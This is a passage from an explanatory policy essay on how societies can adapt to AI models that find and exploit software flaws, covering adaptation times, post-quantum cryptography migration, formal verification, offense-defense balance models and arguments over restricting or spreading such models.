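Uren took a different view of the restriction in June, before GLM-5.3 existed. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a time when anyone could run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He argued that they should spend less effort on export bans and compulsory safeguards and more on securing public and private systems. His forecast had not quite come true by the autumn. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 at building exploits, and with 753 billion parameters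 it was far too large for an ordinary desktop, although an attacker could rent the computers to run it.

Anthropic's position partly matched Uren's. It had expected similar models to spread from the start, and it described Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders. They disagreed about how valuable the extra months were. Uren advised securing computer systems, which the program's partners were trying to do in that time, and they could do it only because the model had not yet spread.

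## How long defenses take to build

In the roughly five months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, while volunteer maintainers patched fewer than 2 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had probably found in their software. The same buffer can be long enough for one defense and far too short for another, so planners need to know what kinds of defense exist and how long each takes to build.

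### Where a defense can act

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm from AI into five steps. Someone develops a capability, other people obtain it, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Containment acts on the first two steps and adaptation on the other three. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use rarer or harder, *defense* makes that use less likely to cause the initial harm, and *remedy* reduces the impact after the initial harm.

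The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular employees to trick them into giving away access. Here the criminal uses an AI model to write the emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells the designs to a foreign state. To avoid such an attack, the manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment more likely. To defend against one, the manufacturer can train staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.

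The remedies are less obvious. The company could keep false documents among the real ones to mislead the buyer. A government could also make working for the foreign state less attractive to engineers, because a stolen design is often hard to use without people who know how to build it.

These measures can add up even if each is weak. Suppose avoidance deters half of the attempts, defense stops 80 percent of the rest, and remedy removes half of the damage from those that succeed. The expected damage falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent of what it would have been. This estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who can get past one measure may be better than average at getting past the others. The measures also take different amounts of time to build. A company can restrict access to its files within weeks, while the international agreements that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for deterring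 attacks on infrastructure would probably take years.

### From a warning to a working defense

According to Bernardi and colleagues, a society that wants to adapt has to keep repeating three steps: assess the risks, choose responses, then implement them and measure whether they work.

Assessment can begin before a model exists, for example with reports of large training runs, and continue with pre-release tests, usage data and incident reports. Early warning can lead to early work on defenses, and Bernardi and colleagues cite the AI Cyber Challenge as an example. The US defense research agency DARPA announced this contest in August 2023, well before AI models were good at finding software flaws. In the final two years later, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the teams' automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43.

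A government choosing a response has to consider how much it would cost and how it would affect harmless uses. Sometimes the best response doesn't exist yet, just as airbags didn't when people first noticed how many drivers were dying.

Implementation is often the slowest step. Governments took decades to act against smoking after scientists understood the harm, and Bernardi and colleagues think acting on AI may be harder, because AI often contributes to harm indirectly. They name three obstacles: people may not agree on what to do, institutions may lack the money and skill to do it, and countries may fail to coordinate.

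### Mosca's inequality

A planner can't tell from the three-step cycle whether there is enough time to finish it. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test of this for cryptography. He was worried about quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers and break the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which would defeat nearly all the public-key cryptography in use at the time. Nobody is known to have built one that large.

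Mosca's test uses three quantities, all in years:

- x, the *shelf life*, is how long the information must stay secret.
- y, the *migration time*, is how long it takes to replace the vulnerable cryptography.
- z, the *collapse time*, is how long it will be until someone can break it.

If the time needed to switch to quantum-safe encryption plus the time the information must stay secret is longer than the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, it is already too late to protect some of the information. How long the information must stay secret matters because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once that computer exists.

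Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years and will finish replacing its cryptography in 9, and an attacker will have a quantum computer in 7. The hospital's systems will be vulnerable for 2 years. But a record that it sends just before finishing must stay secret until year 19, so for 12 years (10 + 9 − 7), the attacker will be able to read some records that should still be secret.

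Without the shelf life, Mosca's test compares the adaptation time with the buffer. If A is the adaptation time, counted from the first warning so that it includes any delay in starting, and B is the buffer, the exposure period is

max(0, A − B).

This is the earlier formula with the wasted time s included in A. As Mosca's x shows, harm can last longer than the exposure. In software, for example, an intruder can leave a hidden way back into a network, which a later patch will not close.

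### Replacing public-key cryptography

People started moving to quantum-resistant cryptography long before the danger arrived. NIST invited cryptographers to propose new methods in 2016, received 82 candidates from 25 countries, and issued the first three standards in August 2024.

Some of those eight years were well spent. In 2022 a researcher broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year two others broke the smallest version of SIKE, a candidate NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had hurried, it might have standardized a scheme that an ordinary computer could break.

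Official deadlines run into the 2030s.

| Who set it | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| US National Security Agency, for national security systems | New equipment must comply from 2027 |
| NIST, in a 2024 draft | Discourage 2,048-bit RSA after 2030; ban all RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 2025 | Complete an inventory by 2028, the most important changes by 2031 and everything by 2035 |
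| European Union, 2025 | Start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk systems by 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035 |
| Google, for its own systems, 2026 | 2029 |

Counting from 2016, the adaptation time is about 19 years, which isn't unusually slow. The US government adopted the successor to DES in 2001, but NIST allowed a strengthened version of DES for encryption until the end of 2023.

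Adoption has been fast where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare reported quantum-resistant encryption on about 2 percent of its connections in early 2024, and on more than half of its traffic from human users by October 2025. Browser makers had turned it on by default, so most of these users got it without doing anything.

Digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, are being replaced more slowly than encryption. A quantum-resistant signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes under NIST's main standard, compared with 64 for a common current type, and a single web connection uses several. It makes sense to replace encryption first, because nobody can forge a signature until a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Signatures are more urgent for devices, such as cars and satellites, that will accept updates signed with an old key for decades.

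The estimated size of a quantum computer that could break widely used encryption has shrunk. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million, running for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies, in minutes. As a form of containment, they kept the details of their method secret and published a mathematical proof that they had it. Google's best chip in late 2024 had 105 qubits, so building these machines would still require large engineering advances.

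In a 2025 survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, experts on average put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at between 28 and 49 percent. If they are right, a country that finishes switching to quantum-resistant encryption in 2035 has roughly a one-in-three chance of being late, even for information that needs to stay secret only briefly.

### What sets the pace

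The new cryptographic methods are public and free. Most of the remaining time is spent finding the old ones, paying for replacements and coordinating the change across many organizations. In 2024 the White House estimated that the migration would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems.

Many organizations don't know where they use the old cryptography, because it is inside products they bought. Government buyers often need certified products, and certification can take more than a year. Industrial controllers can run for 20 years or more, and some have too little memory for the larger keys. A power plant may be able to replace its controllers only during a planned shutdown. Banks and payment networks have to switch together, or payments will fail.

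AI can greatly shorten coding work such as finding old cryptography, rewriting programs and testing the result. It does much less to speed up budgeting, certification or the delivery of new controllers. Suppose a project needs 6 months of coding and 12 months of approvals, purchases and installation. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 12.6 months instead of 18. With a five-month buffer, the exposure falls from 13 months to 7.6.

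Repairing ordinary software flaws follows the same pattern, because AI now finds flaws faster than people can check and install the repairs. The British NCSC also warns, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the system that runs its wards.

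Other adaptation times range from weeks to decades.

| Defense | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| Fixing a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | 43 days (median) |
| First authorized COVID-19 vaccine, from the published sequence | 326 days |
| Cutting memory errors from 76 to 24 percent of Android's security flaws | About 5 years (2019 to 2024) |
| Requiring DNA screening for US federally funded buyers, from the first guidance | 17 years |
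| Quantum-resistant cryptography, from NIST's call to the 2035 deadlines | About 19 years |

Only the first of these fits inside the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

The Android figure comes from Google's decision to write new code in languages that prevent *memory errors*, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. These errors cause many of the most serious flaws. Google left most of the old code alone, but flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, so changing only the new code was enough to bring the total down.

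*Formal verification* can protect existing code. It produces a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never making a memory error, and a small separate program checks every step of the proof. The method took too much work for almost everyone to use. The proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line.

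AI changes how much work it takes to write proofs because a wrong proof does no harm. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that a model may write nonsense, but the checker will reject it and the model can try again. This is not true of most AI work on security, where a person has to judge whether the output is right.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 1.5 million per library.

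The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. Each test runs through a small program that passes the input to the library. Claude had to prove that this program would end normally for every possible input up to a set size. Testing can't prove this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

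According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 of these test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers use other processors, which run different compiled code. A library may also have functions that the test programs never call. A program that never crashes can still have other security flaws, such as accepting a wrong password.

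Even so, this seems to be the most promising defense against the kind of flaw that Mythos Preview is good at exploiting. The 123 libraries are already a noticeable share of the more than 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that security may no longer have to depend on racing to patch the next flaw. That is too optimistic for the next few years, because proofs don't yet cover most software and users still have to install the verified version.

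*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It recommends first verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and planning from the start for how people will adopt the verified code. It also recommends funding other defenses that can protect larger programs sooner.

### Plans, money and people

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned businesses that AI would transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Their advice, which they acknowledged was not new, was to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace products that no longer get updates, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse the response to a break-in.

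Their forecast was good, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than eight weeks later. But most organizations that had not already followed the same advice lacked money, staff or a reason to act, and the statement came with no funds and no legal force. A small water company can't replace its control equipment in a few months, even if an intelligence agency tells it to.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on October 21, calls the present a "defender's window" and asks governments to require AI developers, users and the companies that run the models to secure their own systems. It also asks governments to invest in fixing old problems such as underfunded maintenance. OpenAI's earlier blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposed a resilience plan for the whole US government and a stronger CAISI.

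People had been able to download GLM-5.3 for several weeks when OpenAI published the October proposals. New legal duties usually take a year or more to come into force, so they could help with later models but not with that one. OpenAI can spend its own money sooner. In September, it committed $1 billion to subsidized access to its security tools, training and technical support for organizations that provide essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The company benefits if these organizations become regular customers. They still have to find staff who can install the repairs.

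A government that lacks the capacity to defend everything can adapt faster by defending less. Estonia has faced large cyberattacks since 2007, and *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a country first decide which services must not fail. The paper argues that trying to match attackers' spending is hopeless, because AI makes attacks cheap while the effort needed for defense keeps rising linearly. Its aim is to keep any single incident from being decisive.

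Suppose a country has 1,000 government systems and can strengthen 50 a month. It needs 20 months to protect all of them but only 2 months to protect the 100 most important, which fits within a five-month buffer. The other 900 would still be exposed, so this works only if officials choose the right 100 and can run the country without the rest for a while.

In late August 2017, researchers warned Estonia's government of a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 national identity cards that made it possible to work out a card's secret RSA key. People use the cards to sign documents and log in to public services. The government prepared an online update that moved the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, and on November 3, about nine weeks after the warning, it suspended the old certificates. It could respond this quickly because it had already built a way to update the cards remotely and had staff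 who understood them.

Few governments know whether they could do the same. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's capacity before a shock. It separates the ability to keep an existing system going from the ability to change it. A hospital that restores its old software from backups after an attack has kept its system going, but the software still has the same flaw.

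### Defenses that the next model undoes

Some defenses have to be rebuilt whenever AI improves. If a company uses a model to search its software for flaws and fixes all the ones it finds, a better model may still find more, as Mozilla learned when it began using Mythos Preview.

The exposure repeats each time attackers get a better model. Suppose each new model reaches attackers five months after defenders get it, and defenders need seven months to find and fix the vulnerabilities in their software with it. Defenders are then exposed for two months per model. If new models arrive every six months, defenders are exposed a third of the time for as long as this pattern continues.

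Jason Clinton, deputy head of information security at Anthropic, expects defenders to escape this cycle. In the summary of a June 2026 talk, Clinton (2026) predicted that within two to five years software would stop shipping with security bugs, because every company would run a model like Mythos on its code before release. He called this a "permanent defender advantage". He also expected open models with advanced hacking abilities to appear within 7 to 10 months, according to an account of the same talk in Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026).

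Clinton's figures imply a period of exposure of 14 months (24 − 10) to 53 months (60 − 7). The open model actually came about two months after the talk, which lengthens the range to 22 to 58 months. Clinton also acknowledged that the advantage would reverse "overnight" if the model's weights leaked.

Other defenses last because they don't depend on which side has the better model. Within its scope, a proof that a program makes no memory errors still holds when a stronger model attacks the program. No attacker, however skilled, can reach an offline backup over the network. Proofs need redoing when the code changes, but the defender decides when to change it.

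Spear phishing shows the difference. Companies used to teach staff to look for clumsy spelling, but that advice lost most of its value once AI could write fluent emails. A *passkey*, a login method that uses a secret stored on the user's device, works only on the genuine website. An employee fooled by a fake email has no password to hand over, so the criminal would have to find another way in, such as infecting the device.

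Even a well-chosen defense can become obsolete. The elliptic-curve cryptography that Estonia used to fix its identity cards in 2017 is among the methods that a quantum computer would break, so the cards will have to change again. Engineers now try to build systems that can switch ciphers without new equipment, a property called *cryptographic agility*. This costs more at the start but shortens the adaptation time for every later change.

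## Whether shared capability favors attackers or defenders

A buffer is useful only if defenders can catch up before it ends or soon afterward. Scientists oppose creating mirror bacteria because they doubt that defenders could catch up. Most capabilities, such as finding software flaws, help both attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on which side gains more.

### How to measure the balance

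Informally, the offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Military writers often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this treats the ratio as constant, so that $6 million would always be just enough to defeat $2 million.

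They start instead from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They then choose a level of success, S*, and define the balance as

D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*).

A higher number means an easier attack, and the number is 1/3 in the military example. Because the formula includes D, the balance can shift when both sides invest more, even if their methods stay the same. AI that finds software flaws cheaply has much the same effect as a large increase in both sides' investment.

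### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the search for flaws in a program. Suppose the program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. The average number of usable flaws is then

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

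| Attacker's effort | Usable flaws if the defender matches it | If the defender makes half the effort | If the defender makes twice the effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 12 |
| 40 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| 60 | 24 | 42 | 0 |
| 80 | 16 | 48 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides make a small effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. With equal effort, the number of flaws the attacker can use peaks at 25, when each side has found half the stock. After that, most of the flaws the attacker finds are useless because the defender has found them too. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If the defender makes half the attacker's effort, the peak is twice as high and takes longer to pass.

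Their measure of the balance, the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, shows the same pattern. Suppose the attacker needs 10 usable flaws. Against a defensive effort of 10, the attacker needs an effort of about 11, so the balance is 0.9. Against 50, the attacker needs 20, and the balance rises to 2.5. Against 90, the attacker needs 100, and the balance falls back to 0.9. Above a defensive effort of 90, no amount of effort by the attacker is enough.

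The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left. The first assumption probably makes the model too pessimistic about AI. Two sides using similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, and if each found the same 20, the attacker would have nothing to use. Three groups reported the same cause of the PHP flaws within two weeks, which suggests this overlap is growing. The overlap makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while it is being fixed, but also makes each fix more valuable.

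The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only half, the attacker can still use 50 of the 100, however good both sides' tools become. Volunteer maintainers have fixed far fewer than half of the flaws Mythos Preview found, so better tools could help attackers of open-source software for a long time before they help defenders, unless repairs also speed up.

Some conflicts may never turn in the defender's favor. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires missiles to intercept incoming ones. If each interceptor has an even chance of success and both sides fire 10 missiles, 5 get through on average. If both fire 100, 50 get through. Equal increases on both sides keep helping the attacker because the ship can't fire enough interceptors to block every path through the sky. In software, by contrast, a defender can in principle find every flaw in a program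 that doesn't change.

They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Their reasoning suggests that vaccines alone would be a weak defense, because each one covers only a few of many possible pathogens. Clean indoor air works without identifying the pathogen, so it is a better candidate for a defense that could cover most of the attacker's options.

### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

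In February 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics argued, as security researchers do about software flaws, that attackers would soon have the knowledge anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether that argument applies in other fields.

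Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have it. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. An intelligence agency may gain little from an open hacking model, and a beginner may not know how to use it, but a moderately skilled criminal could gain a lot. Easy-to-use tools extend the benefit to less skilled people, so a finished model helps them more than a research paper without code.

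How much defenders benefit depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness, what the fix costs, and how quickly it reaches everyone who needs it.

| Published knowledge | Can defenders remove the weakness? | How the fix spreads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only by giving up master keys | New locks in each building |
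| A way to make a new virus | Sometimes, though some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine | Vaccination, person by person |
| A way to imitate a person's voice | Not easily, because people rely on voices to recognize each other | Changes in many people's habits |

The second row comes from a real dispute. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher who had earlier found the weakness in the Clipper chip, published the lock flaw in 2003, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. In computer security, publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair, but nobody could send an update to a lock, so secrecy made more sense to the locksmiths.

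Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to fix it. They think AI research is more likely to help attackers on balance, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social behavior that is hard to change. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. Software might detect such calls, but this would require monitoring private conversations, and attackers could train their systems to avoid detection.

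Hacking models don't clearly belong to either group. Defenders can repair each flaw a model finds, as they can any other software flaw. But releasing the model lets attackers find thousands of flaws at once, and software makers don't get the private warning and deadline they normally would. Shevlane and Dafoe's account of easy repair also describes Firefox much better than the hospitals that WannaCry hit.

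They also reject the common defense that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. This is sensible for a profession that can agree on rules, but it is less helpful to one company whose foreign competitors have not agreed to any.

### Newer models against older ones

If leading developers stay ahead, defenders might always have a better model than attackers do. Toner gives the examples of using a GPT-6-level model to stop hacks carried out with a GPT-5-level one, or Claude 5 to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work "to some extent in some cases" and treats it as only one way to use an adaptation buffer.

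Pilz and colleagues also expect leading developers to be able to build defenses against weaker models. Even if extra performance stopped being useful, a developer with more computing power could run more copies of its model. But they doubt that a lead would be enough in biology, where a very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Near a performance ceiling, the underlying balance between attack and defense matters more than the lead.

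Project Glasswing gave some defenders such a lead. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large firms that had Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the excluded firms, those with the model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent.

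This is encouraging, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of a firm's 1,000 disclosed flaws. If the firm then discloses 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share exploited falls from 1.4 to 0.5 percent. Mosk's results are good evidence that disclosing many more flaws did not help attackers, and weaker evidence that the firms' customers became safer. The study did not measure whether those customers installed the fixes. Anthropic also chose the firms, which may differ in other ways from the firms it excluded.

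Firms without the model may have benefited indirectly. Outside researchers who had previously searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. These researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so they seem to have moved to software where they faced less competition from it.

A defender's lead may not be enough, because an attacker may need only one flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. If a company depends on 50 independent repairs, each with a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. Even strong defenders therefore need ways to limit the damage when a repair fails.

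Repairing flaws is harder than it looks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI systems on both exploiting and repairing 209 publicly known flaws.

| AI model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5, the newer of the two OpenAI models, exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. If a defender used GPT-5.5 against an attacker using GPT-5.3-Codex, up to 31 flaws could remain open. The test is somewhat unfair to defenders because it gave both sides the same information about each flaw, whereas a defender with a better model might find the flaw first and have time to retry a failed repair.

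Heldt and colleagues also tested models in five software environments with flaws whose solutions were not public. Models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three, and which role scored higher also varied between models. The two scores use different criteria, so the gaps between them are only rough guides. In 92 of 524 checks made after a model had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked. Some of these checks involved unfinished repairs, but the result is a reason to test a fix against new attacks before relying on it.

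### Giving everyone the best tools

Some people would spread the best models widely instead of reserving them for selected defenders. Saxe (2026), in a July essay against restrictive AI cyber policy, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software that attackers want to break into, so defenders can check it before release. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organization without AI.

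Saxe would make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He expects attackers to avoid services where the provider might catch them and to prefer open models, which are only months behind. He also wants American companies to release stronger open models. He accepts that this would help some attackers but considers it more dangerous for democracies to run their computer systems on models that the Chinese government might influence.

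*Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on AI export controls, supports part of his case. It describes a country whose attackers have the strongest AI while its defenders lack it, because of price, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision. The June order against Anthropic briefly put foreign customers in that position. Restrictions can therefore change the offense-defense balance by determining who gets to use the capability for defense.

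Saxe's case is weaker for organizations that would not use the tools. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

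Many of these organizations were safe because attacking them wasn't profitable. Suppose an attack on a small firm succeeds one time in 20 and earns the criminal $20,000 when it does. Each attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so it makes no financial sense if it takes $3,000 of skilled work. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the firm becomes a target even though its defenses are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect such firms to invest more in security, but probably only after suffering serious damage.

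Defenders also need more reliable tools than attackers do, because an attacker can try again when a tool fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, which makes it hard for critical services to adopt them.

Monitoring may also catch fewer criminals than Saxe hopes. The hacker described earlier used closed models to break into at least 14 companies. Wide access seems most useful where a large provider can repair software for its customers, as DreamHost did when it updated its whole network after the PHP flaws. But many organizations run software of their own that no provider will repair.

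### The precedent of automated flaw-finding

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society has already adapted to tools that find software flaws far better than unaided people can. Their examples are fuzzers, like those behind OSS-Fuzz, and symbolic execution engines, which work out what inputs would take a program down each possible path. Anyone can download such tools, but defenders made them a routine part of testing and could often use them better than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems.

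The precedent is good evidence that freely available tools for finding flaws don't have to favor attackers. But with older tools, people mostly had to work out whether a crash was dangerous and how to exploit it, which gave defenders time. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can do much of this work, which removes that delay. They can also find flaws that older tools miss, such as the one in FFmpeg.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough. Teenagers could once take down major shopping sites and search engines, and better government policy might have reduced the harm. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI, so their case for openness depends on paying to defend these institutions.

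Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month, and defenders find and fix a quarter of all the flaws present each month. The number left after each month's repairs settles at 60. If better tools let defenders fix half the flaws each month, it settles at 20. But if AI also doubles the number of flaws that new code adds, it settles at 40. Defenders are still better off than before, but they never eliminate all the flaws.

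These rates are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. A report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will make the digital world larger and more complex to defend, though it may also reduce the number of network connections that defenders must monitor. Repairs can add flaws too, as the incomplete October fix for PHP showed. If one repair in ten adds a flaw, clearing 100 flaws takes only about 111 repairs, so new code is probably the larger problem.

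Defenders do best if they remove flaws before releasing code, because attackers then never get a chance to exploit them. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and got it fixed before release. Fixing flaws this early gives software makers an advantage that grows as tools improve, provided they search new code as fast as they write it, but old products that nobody maintains don't benefit.

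### Developing defenses first

Governments and funders can also try to change the balance between attackers and defenders before a dangerous capability spreads. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, which they called *differential technology development*. A risk-reducing technology might make a dangerous one safer, protect people from it, or provide the same benefits with less danger, as low-emission energy does.

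Quantum-resistant cryptography is a good example, although its developers did not need this theory. NIST's early start shortened the likely period of exposure without anyone having to stop research on quantum computers.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, similarly wants people to speed up technologies that favor defense without giving more power to central authorities. He argues that decentralized and democratic societies do better when defense is easy, whereas when attack is easy, people live with constant danger or accept a powerful protector who may never give up control.

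He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, people carry devices that detect the virus, and instructions for making a vaccine arrive within weeks. Most people take no action at first, but the filtered air slows the virus, and masks and staying home when infected are then enough to end the outbreak. Some of these technologies don't exist in this form, but air filters do, and they would also help in a pandemic that nobody started deliberately.

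It is often hard to tell which technologies favor defense. A tool that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers can study a detection system to learn how to evade it. Funders could ask what an attacker would gain from having the same tool. A criminal would gain a lot from a flaw finder, but almost nothing from a proof that someone else's program has no memory errors, or from an air filter in someone else's school. These defenses are also safer to publish.

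Defenders also need time to adapt. Buterin says the most compelling objection to his earlier essay came from people in AI safety, who said his plan might work if strong AI were 50 years away, but not if it were three. Three years would be enough to develop some vaccines or buy air filters, but not to replace the world's public-key cryptography.

Buterin prefers to make people legally liable for harm. He would consider extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it in advance. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years so that defenders could prepare. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless several international bodies approved their use each week. Even a plan built on defensive technology may therefore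 need containment when progress is very fast.

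## When containment is still worth its cost

Many people in this debate, including Buterin, would combine new defenses with some restriction. They disagree about which dangers justify restriction, how long it can last, and how much it burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

### Keeping AI from people who cannot be deterred

Hendrycks and colleagues make the fullest case for lasting restriction. They argue that AI could let small groups do things that once took a state, such as engineering a pathogen or damaging a power grid. Threats of sabotage can restrain a rival government, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. They also argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, and that a pathogen can cause enormous harm because it copies itself.

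The case for containment depends mostly on how much a capability favors attackers over defenders. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies often run software they cannot patch, because they cannot shut the system down or the software's maker has gone out of business. For technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that society should spread a technology widely if it favors defense, and restrict it if it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. If it favors attack but the harm would stay local, they call the choice debatable.

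The rule is hard to apply to a hacking model, which may help defenders more in a browser that updates itself every week but attackers more in a water plant with 20-year-old controllers. The paper notes this difference between Chrome and critical infrastructure, but a government has to make one decision about the model. The rule is easier to apply in biology, where fast repair is rarely possible.

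The best reply to the case for containment is Toner's point that a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer part of it, because they don't promise perfect enforcement or try to keep AI from other superpowers. They want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. They think protection against the most capable spies would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

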